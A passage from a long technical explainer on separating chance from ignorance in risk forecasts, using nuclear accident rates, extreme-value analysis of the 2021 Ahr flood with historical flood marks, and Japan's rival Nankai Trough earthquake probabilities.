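People living near one plant have little reason to worry about any of the figures in the middle column. A government deciding whether to prepare for fallout from abroad needs the last column, where the figures vary enormously with the choice of model.

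An expected number of accidents is easily mistaken for a probability. Two months after the Fukushima accident, Benjamin Dessus and Bernard Laponche argued in a French newspaper that a major accident in the European Union within 30 years was a certainty. They counted four destroyed reactors in 14,000 reactor-years, multiplied that rate by Europe's 143 reactors and by 30 years, and got 1.2, or "more than 100%". Escobar Rangel and Lévêque point out that a probability cannot exceed 1. The 1.2 is the expected number of accidents. On the same assumptions, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−1.2), or about 71 percent. Counting Fukushima as a single accident lowers that chance to 46 percent.

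Epistemic uncertainty also makes up a larger share of the variance in the fleet forecast than in the forecast for one plant. With the wide prior, updated to 2026, ignorance of the rate accounts for only 0.004 percent of the variance in whether one reactor melts down next year, but for 14 percent of the variance in the number of accidents across the fleet over ten years and 45 percent over fifty. These figures assume the constant-rate model. A forecaster who gives equal weight to that model and the falling-trend model should put the chance of an accident in the fleet in the next ten years at about 29 percent, and the epistemic share of the ten-year fleet forecast rises from 14 to 36 percent.

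Ten years without a core melt would lower the forecaster's confidence in the constant rate only from 50 to 31 percent, because such a period has a 44 percent chance under the constant rate and a 98 percent chance under the lower one. A single core melt in that time would raise that confidence to 96 percent.

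## The 2021 Ahr flood and the limits of a short river record

Hydrologists can count floods directly, so they don't have to estimate risk from the failure rates of parts, as reactor engineers did. But the floods that kill people are often far larger than any a gauge has measured. The Ahr, a small tributary of the Rhine in western Germany, had such a flood on the night of 14 July 2021. According to LfU's *Jahresbericht 2021*, the annual report of the state environment agency, 103 mm of rain fell on the river's catchment in 24 hours, one and a half times the average for the whole of July. At the Altenahr gauge, the water rose seven metres in six hours and reached about ten metres. The previous record, since measurements began in 1946, was 3.7 metres. The flood destroyed the gauge and killed 134 people in the valley.

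In *Analyse der Hochwassergefährdung im Ahrtal unter Berücksichtigung historischer Hochwasser*, Vorogushyn, Apel and colleagues (2022) calculated how often a flood like the one in 2021 should occur. Using the 74 years of gauge data up to 2019, they got a return period of more than 100 million years. When they added five older floods, including those of 1804 and 1910, it fell to about 8,700 years.

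### From yearly peaks to a 100-year flood

A 100-year flood is the flow that a river has a 1 percent chance of exceeding in any one year. A house that such a flood would just reach has a 26 percent chance of flooding at least once in 30 years. Hydrologists usually can't take this flow directly from the record, because a 74-year record has a 48 percent chance of containing no flood of that size. Instead, they estimate it by fitting a curve to the highest flow of each year and extending the curve.

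The usual curve is the generalized extreme value (GEV) distribution. Sisson, Pericchi and Coles (2005), in *A case for a reassessment of the risks of extreme hydrological hazards*, explain the theory behind it. If the highest of many values, suitably rescaled, settles into any stable distribution as the number of values grows, that distribution must be a GEV. The chance that a year's highest flow is no more than z is

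G(z) = exp{−[1 + ξ(z − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ)}

The location μ sets the size of a typical yearly peak, and the scale σ sets how much the peaks vary. The shape ξ determines how quickly floods become rarer as they get larger. If it is negative, floods have an upper limit. If it is zero, the curve is a Gumbel distribution, whose tail falls exponentially. If it is positive, the tail is "heavy" and falls more slowly than that. To find the T-year flood, set G(z) to 1 − 1/T and solve for z:

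z = μ + (σ/ξ) × {[−ln(1 − 1/T)]^(−ξ) − 1}

For the gauge record at Altenahr, Vorogushyn and colleagues estimated a shape parameter of 0.06 and a 100-year flood of 227 cubic metres per second (m³/s). Their results imply a location parameter of about 73 m³/s and a scale parameter of about 29 m³/s.

### Why the shape is the hardest parameter to learn

The next table keeps that location and scale and changes only the shape. The last column uses 1,090 m³/s, the peak that Vorogushyn and colleagues assumed for July 2021.

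| Shape | 2-year flood (m³/s) | 10-year flood | 100-year flood | 1,000-year flood | Return period of 1,090 m³/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Gumbel) | 84 | 138 | 206 | 273 | 1.7 quadrillion years |
| 0.06 | 84 | 143 | 227 | 321 | 160 million years |
| 0.16 | 84 | 152 | 270 | 439 | 130,000 years |
| 0.26 | 84 | 162 | 330 | 634 | 7,300 years |
| 0.40 | 84 | 179 | 457 | 1,149 | 880 years |

All five curves give the same 2-year flood, and their 10-year floods differ by at most 30 percent. A 74-year record should contain about seven floods above the 10-year level and fewer than one above the 100-year level. It therefore has very few floods large enough to show which shape is right.

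Sisson and colleagues fitted the GEV to 35 years of rainfall data from the airport in San Juan, Puerto Rico. The standard error was 9 percent of the estimate for the location, 17 percent for the scale and 83 percent for the shape. The shape estimate was 0.24, with a standard error of 0.20. For water volumes in Lake Managua in Nicaragua, 65 years of data gave a shape of 0.21 with a standard error of 0.11. If errors shrink with the square root of the number of years, a 74-year record would give a standard error of about 0.10 to 0.14 for the shape, which is too large to distinguish reliably between shapes of 0.06 and 0.26. Reducing the error to 0.05 would take between 300 and 600 years of data.

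By the 3/n bound, 74 years without a flood of 1,090 m³/s rule out only a yearly chance above 4 percent. The figure of 100 million years therefore came almost entirely from extending the fitted curve to flows more than four times as large as any the gauge had measured.

### What the old flood marks added

People in the Ahr valley carved the heights of earlier floods into the walls of their houses. Researchers had used these marks and old cross-sections of the river to estimate peaks of 1,090 m³/s for the 1804 flood (range 850 to 1,440) and 500 m³/s for the 1910 flood. They had also estimated the peaks of smaller floods in 1888, 1918 and 1920.

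The official flood statistics used none of this. Before July 2021, their 100-year flood at Altenahr was 241 m³/s, according to Heimatjahrbuch Kreis Ahrweiler's *Das Ahr Hochwasser im Juli 2021 die Wiederholung von 1804* (2023). That was just above the highest flow the gauge had measured, 236 m³/s in June 2016. The hazard maps also showed an "extreme" flood, which the authorities on the Ahr usually calculated by multiplying the 100-year flow by 1.26. At Altenahr, that would have been about 304 m³/s, less than a third of the 1804 estimate.

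Vorogushyn and colleagues combined the old floods with the gauge data by building 10,000 artificial records, each between 228 and 260 years long. For each record, they drew a flow for every historical flood from its range of possible values. They filled the years without measurements with random draws from the smaller gauged floods, assuming nobody would have recorded floods of that size. They also started each record some years before 1804, because a record that begins with its largest flood makes such floods look too common. Then they fitted a GEV distribution to each record.

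They adapted this method from Bomers, Schielen and Hulscher (2019), in *Decreasing uncertainty in flood frequency analyses by including historic flood events*, who used it to extend the record of the Rhine by about 600 years. On the Ahr, it changed the results as follows:

| | Gauge record only | With historical floods (90 percent range) |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.06 | 0.26 (about 0.1 to 0.4) |
| 100-year flood | 227 m³/s | 315 m³/s (269 to 365) |
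| 1,000-year flood | 322 m³/s | 609 m³/s (465 to 795) |
| Return period of 1,090 m³/s | over 100 million years | 8,700 years (2,600 to 58,700) |

The new 100-year flood is larger than the old extreme scenario. Applying the factor of 1.26 to the gauge-only estimate of 227 m³/s gives an extreme flow of 286 m³/s, which has a return period of 419 years on the gauge-only curve. At that rate, the chance of three or more such floods in 218 years is under 2 percent, but three occurred, in 1804, 1910 and 2021. The period begins and ends with a flood, which somewhat exaggerates the evidence. On the new curve, a flow of 286 m³/s has a return period of about 70 years, so about three such floods would be expected in 218 years.

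The new curve still seems to underestimate how often the very largest floods occur. If a flood of 1,090 m³/s came once in 8,700 years on average, the chance that another would follow within 217 years of the one in 1804 was 2.5 percent. At 2,600 years, the lower end of the range, the chance was 8 percent.

Nobody knows exactly how large the 2021 flood was. *It could have been much worse* (Vorogushyn, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports reconstructions from 750 to 1,100 m³/s. The lower estimates partly account for debris that blocked bridges and raised the water level behind them. At 750 m³/s, the return period would be about 2,100 years on the new curve and 2 million years on the old one.

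Flood deposits can extend the record further back than marks on house walls. idw's *Sediments of the Ahr river show recurring high-magnitude flood events* (2026) reports that researchers led by Christoph Zielhofer of Leipzig University found deposits in the valley floor from the floods of 2021, 1910 and 1804, and from an unknown flood near the end of the 5th century. An abstract of the work, *Fluvial deposits of the Ahr river reveal recurring high magnitude flood events*, dates the oldest to about the 6th century. Four floods in some 1,500 years would average one every 380 years or so. But three of them came in the 218 years from 1804 to 2021, so either later floods washed away some of the older deposits or large floods have become more common.

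### Separating chance from ignorance

Merz and Thieken (2005), in *Separating natural and epistemic uncertainty in flood frequency analysis*, call aleatory uncertainty "natural". They represent it by the distribution function, or flood curve, so uncertainty about which curve is right is epistemic.

The two curves for the Ahr show how much each kind of uncertainty can contribute. For each curve, the table gives the largest flood to expect in the next 100 years if that curve is exactly right.

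| Curve | Median | 90 percent range from chance alone |
|---|---|---|
| Gauge record only | 241 m³/s | 186 to 352 m³/s |
| With historical floods | 351 m³/s | 227 to 733 m³/s |

The range in each row is due to chance alone, while the difference between the rows is due to uncertainty about which curve is right. If the curves get equal weight, epistemic uncertainty accounts for about a third of the variance on a logarithmic scale. The historical floods widen the range from chance because they point to a heavier tail, so better data increased the estimate of natural uncertainty.

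Some of the natural uncertainty comes from where a storm happens to go. In 2021, much of the heaviest rain fell outside the Ahr's catchment. Vorogushyn and colleagues (2025) simulated the same storm 15 to 25 km further east and found that the flood peak at Altenahr would have been about 32 percent higher.

### Winter floods and summer floods

Fitting a GEV to all the yearly peaks assumes that the same kind of process produces small and large floods. On the Ahr, most yearly peaks come in winter, but the floods of 1804, 1888, 1910, 2016 and 2021 all came in summer. If summer storms produce a separate, heavier-tailed kind of flood, the many winter floods are mostly evidence about the wrong process. Vorogushyn and colleagues suspect this, and conclude that extreme floods could be much more likely than even their new curve implies.

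The rainfall supports a return period shorter than 8,700 years for the flood. The 2025 study cites return periods of 400 to 500 years for the rain. A flood like this also needs wet ground, so it should be rarer than the rain, but the 8,700-year estimate would be right only if about one such storm in 20 caused a flood of this size.

*Prediction of Extraordinarily High Floods Emerging From Heterogeneous Flow* (Mushtaq, 2023) examines 11 German cases in which some floods were far larger than usual. In these catchments, different processes produced the ordinary peaks, and at least one process had a heavy tail. A model that treated the processes separately could reproduce the observed flood curves. But separating them leaves fewer floods for estimating each set of parameters, as when Ruth divided her dams into groups.

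### The Venezuelan rain of 1999

On 15 December 1999, more than 410 mm of rain fell in one day at Maiquetía airport on the coast of Venezuela, almost three times the previous record. *Anticipating catastrophes through extreme value modelling* (Coles and Pericchi, 2003) notes that earlier analyses had given no particular cause for concern. Those analyses used the Gumbel distribution, which fixes the shape parameter at zero. Fixing the shape in this way is like the Shuttle manager's prior, which practically excluded high risks.

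The earlier analyses also used only the best-fitting curve, whereas the predictive probability averages over all the curves that the data allow:

P(Z > z | data) = ∫ P(Z > z | μ, σ, ξ) p(μ, σ, ξ | data) dμ dσ dξ

Sisson and colleagues compared both choices for the Venezuelan rain and for the water that Hurricane Mitch brought to Lake Managua in 1998. The table gives each event's return period, estimated from earlier data.

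| Model | Venezuela, 1999 | Lake Managua, 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Gumbel, best fit | 17.6 million years | 824,000 years |
| Gumbel, averaged | 2.2 million years | 343,000 years |
| GEV, best fit | 4,280 years | 916 years |
| GEV, averaged | 660 years | 311 years |

Letting the shape vary makes the largest difference, but averaging over the GEV's parameters makes the Venezuelan rain another 6.5 times more likely. The Ahr curves show why averaging has this effect. Suppose a forecaster thinks shapes of 0.06 and 0.26 are equally likely. The middle shape, 0.16, gives a flood of 1,090 m³/s a yearly probability of about 1 in 130,000. But the average of the probabilities from the two shapes is about 1 in 15,000, because the heavier tail contributes practically all of it and including the lighter tail can at most halve the heavier tail's probability.

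Coles and Pericchi also used every very wet day, where earlier analysts had used only the wettest day of each year, and let the wet and dry seasons have different parameters. When fitted only to data from before the disaster, their model gives a return period of about 130 years, or roughly a one-in-three chance of such rain within 50 years. *A fully probabilistic approach to extreme rainfall modeling* (Coles, Pericchi and Sisson, 2003) likewise concludes that the rain was extreme but not implausible.

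Adding the disaster to the data shortens the return period from 130 to 70 years, or from 260 to 116 in a model without seasons. This change is modest for an event almost three times the old record, which suggests that the model had already accounted for most of the danger. Sisson and colleagues also estimated the number of seasons from the data. This hardly changed the return periods, although adding the disaster lowered the probability of exactly two seasons from 87 to 58 percent.

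These analyses came after the disaster, so the modellers knew which event their model had to make plausible. A GEV and averaging are easy to defend on general grounds, but the drop from 660 to 130 years depends on more specific choices that someone in 1998 might not have made.

Averaging can also exaggerate the size of rare events. For San Juan, the averaged GEV gives a 1,000-year rainfall of 1,404 mm in one day, against 312 mm from the best-fitting Gumbel. Hydrologists told Sisson and colleagues that such figures were physically unrealistic, and building for them could be unaffordable. One remedy is to cut the curve off at a physical maximum, but Sisson and colleagues recommend this only if the maximum is known. Another would be to base the prior for the shape parameter on many similar rivers or weather stations, as Broccardo and colleagues did for the ground's response to pumping.

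### Why a fatter tail can go with a lower long-run chance

Averaging raised the estimated probability of an extreme flood on the Ahr, whereas not knowing the flood rate at Clara's levee lowered her chance of at least one flood in a century. The results differ because Clara's two calculations used the same average yearly rate, while the Ahr comparison is between the average yearly probability and the much lower one from the middle curve.

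Both effects appear in a forecast for the next 10,000 years, again with equal weight on shapes of 0.06 and 0.26. The middle curve gives a 7 percent chance of at least one flood of 1,090 m³/s. Treating the average yearly probability of 1 in 15,000 as the known rate gives 49 percent. The correct calculation averages the 10,000-year chances for the two shapes and gives 37 percent, because if the lighter tail is right there will almost certainly be no such flood.

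### A record from a changing climate

All the curves so far assume that the chance of a flood is the same every year. This is doubtful in a warming climate, because warmer air can hold more water. Attribution studies use climate models to compare the chance of an event in today's climate with its chance in a cooler one. In their 2025 study, Vorogushyn and colleagues cite estimates that 1.2 °C of warming had made one-day rain like that of July 2021 between 1.2 and 9 times more likely. If the return period of such rain is now 400 years, it was between 480 and 3,600 years before industrialization. At 2 °C of warming, a further increase in likelihood by a factor of 1.2 to 1.4 would shorten it to about 290 to 330 years. River flow can increase by a larger percentage than rainfall. One simulation of the 2021 storm in a climate 2 °C warmer produced 11 to 18 percent more rain in the region, but raised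 the peak flow at Altenahr by up to 39 percent.

The simplest way to allow for such non-stationarity is to let the location change steadily:

μ(t) = μ₀ + μ₁t

This adds one parameter, and a trend in the scale would add another, all to be estimated from the same few decades of data. On the gauge-only curve, yearly peaks at Altenahr have a standard deviation of about 41 m³/s. A straight line fitted to 74 such peaks gives the total change over the record with a standard error of about

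41 × √(12/74) ≈ 17 m³/s

The average yearly peak is about 90 m³/s, so the measured change would have to be more than a third of that to be statistically significant.

Some hydrologists favor such a model because they consider a constant curve indefensible in a warming climate, while others argue that a trend from a short record adds more error than it removes. If the average yearly peak changes steadily, the trend model estimates it more accurately on average than the constant model only when the true change over the record is larger than the standard error of the estimated change. On the Ahr, this break-even change is 17 m³/s, or nearly a fifth of the average peak. A trend that is too small to be significant can still be worth including, but only if there is another reason to believe in it, such as the physics of warmer air.

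Climate change and changes in land cover also make old floods less useful as evidence. Stenger-Wolf, Sauter and colleagues (2026), in *Wirkanalyse und Umsetzungsbewertung einzugsgebietsweiter Retentionspotenziale für die Ahr*, report that forest covered only about 30 percent of the catchment in the early 19th century, compared with 55 percent today. The same rain might therefore have run off faster in 1804. This justifies wider error bars on the old floods but hardly justifies leaving them out, since the estimate for the 2021 flood from the gauge record alone was off by a factor of at least 10,000 compared with the estimate from the longer record.

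### How agencies use historical floods

In the United States, federal agencies follow Bulletin 17C, a guideline the US Geological Survey published in 2018. It uses the log-Pearson type III distribution instead of the GEV, and the skew of that distribution has much the same role as the GEV's shape. Analysts can enter an old flood as a range of possible flows. For years without a gauge, they state a perception threshold, the smallest flood that somebody would have recorded. A century without any reports then counts as 100 years of floods below the threshold. Because one river's record gives only a rough estimate of the skew, the guideline combines that estimate with one from the surrounding region.

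German practice was less consistent before the Ahr flood. According to Vorogushyn and colleagues, the water industry's technical guideline recommended using historical floods, but the rules for official hazard maps didn't require it. The extreme scenario on those maps also varied by state, from a 200-year flood in Brandenburg to roughly a 1,000-year flood in Baden-Württemberg. The researchers propose using a 1,000-year flood everywhere and adding the outline of the largest reliably documented flood to each map.

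Vorogushyn and colleagues tested this on the Ahr by simulating a flood with the 1804 peak. It covered almost the same area as the 2021 flood, including large parts of Bad Neuenahr-Ahrweiler, where 69 of the 134 people who died had lived. The official extreme map had shown little danger to the town's built-up areas. Mapping the 1804 flood would not have required an estimate of its return period. The researchers say nobody can know whether a better map would have saved lives, since that depended on decisions made during the night.

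The authorities have since raised the official 100-year flood at Altenahr from 241 to 500 m³/s, according to Stenger-Wolf and colleagues. But 500 m³/s is roughly a 500-year flood on the curve that Vorogushyn and colleagues fitted with the historical floods, so the two estimates of how often the river will reach that flow still differ by a factor of about five.

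## Two official probabilities for the next Nankai Trough earthquake

Japan's Earthquake Research Committee, a government panel, publishes two rival forecasts for the Nankai Trough, whereas the two estimates of how often the Ahr reaches 500 m³/s came from different groups. On 26 September 2025, the committee put the chance of a great earthquake along the trough within 30 years at "60 to 90 percent or higher" by one method and "20 to 50 percent" by another. These ranges replaced a single figure of about 80 percent, although nothing had changed in the fault.

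The Nankai Trough runs for about 700 km off south-western Japan, where one plate of the Earth's crust slides beneath another at a few centimetres a year. The plates stick, strain builds up, and every century or two one or more earthquakes of about magnitude 8 release it. The last two struck in 1944 and 1946. *Nankai Trough megaquake* (2025), an article from Japan's science and technology agency (JST), reports the government's worst-case estimate of 298,000 deaths in the next earthquake.

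The committee's summary of its revision, 地震調査研究推進本部's *南海トラフの地震活動の長期評価（第二版一部改訂）について* (2025), lists the earlier forecasts:

| Date | Chance within 30 years |
|---|---|
| 2001 | about 50% for the eastern part of the trough, 40% for the western part |
| 2013 | 60–70% for the whole trough |
| 2014 | about 70% |
| 2018 | 70–80% |
| January 2025 | about 80% |
| September 2025 | 60–90% or higher, and 20–50% |

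Between 2013 and January 2025, the forecast rose only because time passed without an earthquake. The Japan Meteorological Agency's leaflet *長期評価の地震発生確率値について* (2025) explains that in the last of these rises, the calculated probability went up by about one percentage point, and the rest of the increase in the published figure came from rounding. AFP's *Japan megaquake' probability up to 82%* (2025) gives the unrounded ranges as 74 to 81 percent before the rise and 75 to 82 percent after.

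In 2013 the committee had also calculated a lower probability, 10 to 30 percent, by the second method, but it put this figure in the explanatory notes and never updated it. It moved the method into the main text in 2025, after questions from experts and in parliament.

### Strain that climbs to a threshold

The lower figure comes from the Brownian passage time model, which the committee uses for most other offshore earthquakes. This is a renewal model, meaning that the chance of the next earthquake depends on the time since the last one. Strain starts from the same level after each earthquake and rises at an average rate λ. Smaller earthquakes and other disturbances push it up or down at random, and the fault breaks when the strain has risen by a fixed amount s. If σ measures the size of the disturbances, the average wait μ and the relative spread α (the standard deviation of the wait divided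 by its mean) are

μ = s/λ

α = σ/√(λs)

The probability density of a wait of t years is

f(t) = √(μ/(2πα²t³)) × exp(−(t − μ)²/(2μα²t))

Let F(t) be the chance that the wait is no longer than t years. By January 2025, 79 years had passed, so the chance of an earthquake in the next 30 was

P = [F(109) − F(79)] / [1 − F(79)]

The full report, 地震調査研究推進本部's *南海トラフの地震活動の長期評価（第二版一部改訂）* (2025), applies this to the six earthquakes since 1361, counting earthquakes that struck different parts of the trough within a few years of each other as one. The five intervals between them were about 137, 106, 103, 147 and 91 years. The committee estimates μ at 117.4 years and α at 0.20, which gives F(79) = 2.8 percent, F(109) = 39 percent and P = 37 percent. A Poisson process with the same average interval would give 23 percent.

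Five intervals don't determine μ and α very precisely, so the committee drew 100,000 pairs of values from the posterior and calculated the 30-year probability for each. The results average about 40 percent, and the official "20 to 50 percent" is the range that contains 70 percent of them. Kaplan and Garrick would call this a probability of frequency.

The choice of earthquakes matters as much as the spread:

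| Earthquakes used | 70 percent range | Average, to the nearest ten |
|---|---|---|
| All nine since 684 | 8–20% | 20% |
| The same, without 1605 | 1–10% | 10% |
| The six since 1361 (official choice) | 20–50% | 40% |
| The same, without 1605 | 4–30% | 20% |
| The last three | 6–40% | 30% |

The committee preferred the six earthquakes since 1361 because it thinks the record is complete from then on. An earthquake missing from the earlier record would make the intervals look too long. The 1605 earthquake is a more doubtful inclusion, because it caused a large tsunami but little shaking, and some researchers suspect that it happened somewhere else. The committee counts it as part of the natural variety of the trough's earthquakes, but accepts that leaving it out would be better if it proves unrelated to the trough. With these choices, the lower of the two official forecasts is the highest of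 the five that this method gave.

### Three uplifts at one harbour

The higher figure comes from the time-predictable model, which also uses the size of the last earthquake. In this model, strain rises steadily to a fixed limit, but each earthquake releases a different amount. A bigger earthquake releases more strain, which then takes longer to return to the limit, so the wait for the next earthquake is longer.

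The evidence for this at the Nankai Trough comes from Murotsu, a small port on the island of Shikoku. The harbour rises suddenly in each great earthquake and sinks slowly in between. On the traditional figures, it rose 1.8 metres in 1707, 147 years before the next earthquake, and 1.2 metres in 1854, about 91 years before the next. Those rises total 3.0 metres over 238 years, or 12.6 mm a year. At that rate, the harbour would take about 91 years to lose the 1.15 metres it gained in 1946. The committee calculated 88.2 years.

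Until 2025 the committee used 88.2 years as the average wait in the Brownian formula, with a spread of either 0.20 or 0.24. For January 2025, a spread of 0.20 gives 82 percent and 0.24 gives 75 percent, the two ends of the range that AFP reported. The range therefore reflected uncertainty about the spread but not possible errors in the three uplift figures.

The uplift figures were far from exact. The main evidence for 1707 is the papers of the Kubono family, who served as harbour wardens and recorded the depth of the water. Historians disagree about which of two measuring rods the surveyors used. One rod gives an uplift of 1.7 to 1.9 metres, and the other gives 1.4 to 1.5. The post-earthquake depth was measured about 50 years after the earthquake, so later ground movement or work on the harbour may have affected it. A second document gives 2.1 to 2.4 metres, but apparently from hearsay.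 Neither of the two documents for 1854 has a known margin of error. Even the 1946 figure needed correcting, because it came from a neighbouring port eight months after the earthquake.

| Earthquake | Old uplift | New average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1707 | 1.8 m | 1.83 m | 0.51 m |
| 1854 | 1.2 m | 1.13 m | 0.52 m |
| 1946 | 1.15 m | 1.02 m | 0.06 m |

The averages barely changed, but the errors have a large effect on the forecast. If the harbour rose 1.45 metres in 1707 and the other two uplifts equal their new averages, it sank at 10.8 mm a year and the expected wait after 1946 is 94 years. If it rose 2.25 metres, it sank at 14.2 mm a year and the expected wait is 72 years, which ended in 2018.

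The committee classes the disagreement between readings of the documents as epistemic and the measurement error as aleatory. For a forecast of the next earthquake, both are epistemic, because the harbour rose by a definite amount in 1707 and the only uncertainty is what that amount was.

### The revised model and its critics

The old method also had a flaw in its logic. The Brownian model assumes that every earthquake releases the same strain, while the time-predictable model assumes that the amounts differ. The committee's new "slip-size dependent" model combines the two consistently by letting the strain that has to build up again depend on the last uplift, u:

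μ = βu

α² = γ²β/u

Here β is the number of years the harbour takes to sink by one unit of height, and γ is the size of the random disturbances. The formulas are the earlier ones for μ and α, with u in place of s. A larger uplift makes the wait longer and less variable relative to its length.

The new estimates are 95.9 years for μ and 0.17 for α. Putting them directly into the formula gives 77 percent. Averaging over the values of β and γ that fit the data gives about 70 percent, with a 70 percent range of 60 to 90 percent or higher. The committee reports any value from 94.5 percent up as "90 percent or higher", which is why Jiji Press' *Japan Revises Nankai Trough Megaquake Probability* (2025) gave the range as 60 to 94.5. Allowing for the errors widened the range from 7 points to more than 30 and lowered its centre.

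The range may still be too narrow. With only three uplifts, the result depends on the prior, and the committee used the same few observations twice by centring the prior for β on the value that best fitted the data.

Critics doubt the time-predictable model itself. One harbour may not represent a 700 km fault whose earthquakes break different sections. The model has failed in studies of small earthquakes that repeat on the same patch of fault. Researchers also disagree about whether it fits the Nankai record back to 684.

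The strongest evidence against the model comes from ground surveys. The model implies that Murotsu sinks by about 11 mm a year, but recent measurements suggest 5 to 7 mm. Even at 7 mm a year, the harbour would take 146 years to sink the 1.02 metres it rose in 1946, and the 30-year probability would be only about 10 percent. The committee replies that the measurements cover a short recent period and may include slow movements unrelated to the locked plates. Given that uncertainty, it is fair neither to reject the model outright nor to treat the higher forecast as more reliable.

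### Chance, parameters and the choice of model

The uncertainty about whether the earthquake will come within 30 years has three sources. The first is chance. Even if μ were known to be 117.4 years and α to be 0.20, the interval between earthquakes would still have a standard deviation of 23 years. The second is not knowing the exact parameters, which produces the range in each official probability. The third is not knowing which model is right, which produces the gap between the two ranges.

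The law of total variance can separate all three if a forecaster gives each model a weight. The table uses the rounded averages of 40 and 70 percent. It also assumes standard deviations of about 15 percentage points for the lower forecast and 23 for the higher, estimated roughly from the published ranges.

| Weight on the uplift model | Chance of an earthquake in 30 years | Variance from chance | From unknown parameters | From the choice of model |
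|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 91% | 9% | 0% |
| 25% | 48% | 81% | 12% | 7% |
| 50% | 55% | 76% | 15% | 9% |
| 75% | 63% | 73% | 19% | 7% |
| 100% | 70% | 75% | 25% | 0% |

If the models are weighted equally, the choice of model accounts for 9 percent of the total variance and a little over a third of the epistemic variance, though it caused nearly all the public argument. Leaving out the 1605 earthquake would lower the interval model's average from 40 to 20 percent and raise the share of total variance due to the choice of model to 25 percent.

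The importance of the model also depends on the period of the forecast:

| Period from January 2025 | Uplift model | Interval model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | nearly 0–40% | 0.07–9% |
| 20 years | 20–80% | 6–30% |
| 30 years | 60–90% or higher | 20–50% |
| 40 years | 80–90% or higher | 40–70% |
| 50 years | 90% or higher | 60–90% |

The two models' ranges overlap at 10, 20 and 50 years but not at 30 or 40. Both models make an earthquake unlikely in the next few years and likely within 50 years, but their probabilities differ clearly over 30 years, the period Japan uses for all its official forecasts.

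The committee says that a meaningful test of the two models would take a great many earthquakes. Under Bayes' rule, a forecaster who starts with equal weights on the models would raise the weight on the uplift model only from 50 to 64 percent if an earthquake came within 30 years, and would lower it to 33 percent if none came. Measurements of how fast the harbour and the seabed are moving could help distinguish the models much sooner.

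### What a quiet year does when strain builds up

When a forecaster estimates an unknown constant rate, as Clara did at her levee, each year without an event lowers the forecast. A forecaster who applied this method to the six Nankai earthquakes would have put the chance of another earthquake within 30 years at 19.84 percent in January 2025 and 19.81 percent a year later.

In a renewal model, a year without a great earthquake has two opposite effects on the forecast. It adds strain, which brings the fault closer to breaking, but it is also slight evidence that the average wait is longer than the forecaster thought. The committee's annual update, 地震調査研究推進本部's *長期評価による地震発生確率値の更新について* (2026), shows both effects. No great earthquake came in 2025, and the uplift model's estimate of the average wait rose from 95.9 to 96.5 years.

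With the average held at 95.9, the extra year of strain would have raised the 30-year probability from 76.6 to 77.9 percent. The longer average brings it back down to 76.9. So learning cancelled about three quarters of the increase. (These figures use the best estimates of μ and α, not the full average over the posterior.)

The interval model's average stayed at 117.4 years. The model had given an earthquake in 2025 a chance of only about 0.5 percent, compared with 2 percent for the uplift model, so a year without one provided little new information. The interval model's 10-year probability range rose from 0.07–9 percent to 0.2–10 percent. Both official 30-year ranges were unchanged after rounding and remain current.

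Today's forecast of a fixed event, such as an earthquake before 2055, must equal the average of tomorrow's possible forecasts. The 30-year forecast can rise without breaking this rule because its window moves. In January 2026 the window moved on to 2056, dropping a year in which the earthquake had not happened and adding one in which it is much more likely.

### One forecast or two

The committee listed both figures because it found no scientific reason to rank one model above the other. Since 2013, its policy has been to print rival interpretations side by side when the evidence allows more than one. JST adds that the two ranges should not be combined into "20 to 90 percent or higher", because they come from separate calculations. Combining them would also lose statistical information, because each range contains 70 percent of one model's results, but no such percentage is stated for the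 combined range.

The committee then advised local governments to stress that both figures fall in the highest of three ranks, which starts at 26 percent. Where officials need a number, it prefers the higher one, on the principle of "act when in doubt". It also pointed out that existing disaster plans remain valid because 60 to 90 percent includes the old figure of 80.

Takashi Namba, the mayor of Shizuoka, called the gap between the figures "extremely confusing" for citizens, according to Tokyo Weekender. Tatsuya Ito, the mayor of Tokoname, feared that a wider range would make people less careful. An official in Wakayama found it hard to predict how residents would react, and one in Kochi expected to focus on the higher figure.

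Some seismologists had the opposite complaint, that the old 80 percent figure was inflated because the committee used a special model for the Nankai Trough and a different one, which gives lower probabilities, elsewhere. Publishing the 20 to 50 percent range partly answers this objection, but the advice to stress the higher figure weakens that answer.

"Act when in doubt" is a sensible rule for deciding what to build, but it isn't evidence about the fault. Suppose a seawall costs a tenth of the loss it would prevent if the earthquake came within 30 years. It is worth building at any probability above 10 percent, and the averages of both official forecasts are far above that. A measure that costs half of the loss it would prevent is worth the money at 70 percent but not at 40, and a council that has heard only the higher figure will not know that the case depends on a disputed model. Similarly,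 both forecasts fall in the top rank, but the interval model's would not if the 1605 earthquake were left out. Its average would then be about 20 percent, which is in the middle rank.

A more useful report would give both forecasts, explain in a sentence why they differ, and add an average with its weights stated. With equal weights, that average is 55 percent. Some uncertainty remains whichever model is used. According to Jiji Press, the committee's chair, Naoshi Hirata, said that the earthquake may be more than 30 years away but may come within a year.

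### Logic trees

Engineers who assess earthquake hazard for dams or nuclear plants need a single level of shaking to design for, so they can't stop at two forecasts. They usually use a logic tree to combine rival models. Each fork in the tree is a question that the evidence leaves open, such as which recurrence model is right, and each branch is a possible answer with a weight. The weight of a complete path is the product of the weights along it. Analysts calculate the hazard for every path, including the aleatory uncertainty in each calculation, and the spread of the results shows the epistemic uncertainty.

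A small tree for the Nankai Trough could first split equally between the uplift and interval models. The interval branch could then split equally on whether 1605 counts. The 30-year probability would be

0.5 × 70 + 0.25 × 40 + 0.25 × 20 = 50 percent

The committee already used such a tree to estimate the 1707 uplift. It had two documents and two possible measuring rods, saw no grounds for preferring any of the four combinations, and gave each a weight of one quarter. Differences between the four account for about 31 percent of the variance in the estimate. The committee also saw no grounds for preferring either of the two earthquake models, but it declined to assign weights to them.

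The inconsistency is partly defensible. A wrong weight on a measuring rod changes the forecast only modestly, while the weights on the models largely determine the headline probability. Weights are also judgments, and a tree can't include a model that nobody has thought of. But readers who see two unweighted forecasts will weight them anyway, and officials who stress only the higher one in effect give it a weight of 100 percent.

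### Turning chance into something learnable

The uplift model adds a branch and also turns some of the aleatory uncertainty into epistemic uncertainty. The difference between waits of 147 and 91 years is chance in the interval model, but in the uplift model most of it follows from the size of the previous earthquake. Estimated from only the last three earthquakes, the spread α is 0.34 for the interval model and 0.17 for the uplift model. But the forecaster now has to know how far a harbour rose in 1707, which is why unknown parameters account for 25 percent of the variance in the uplift forecast and only 9 percent in the official interval forecast.

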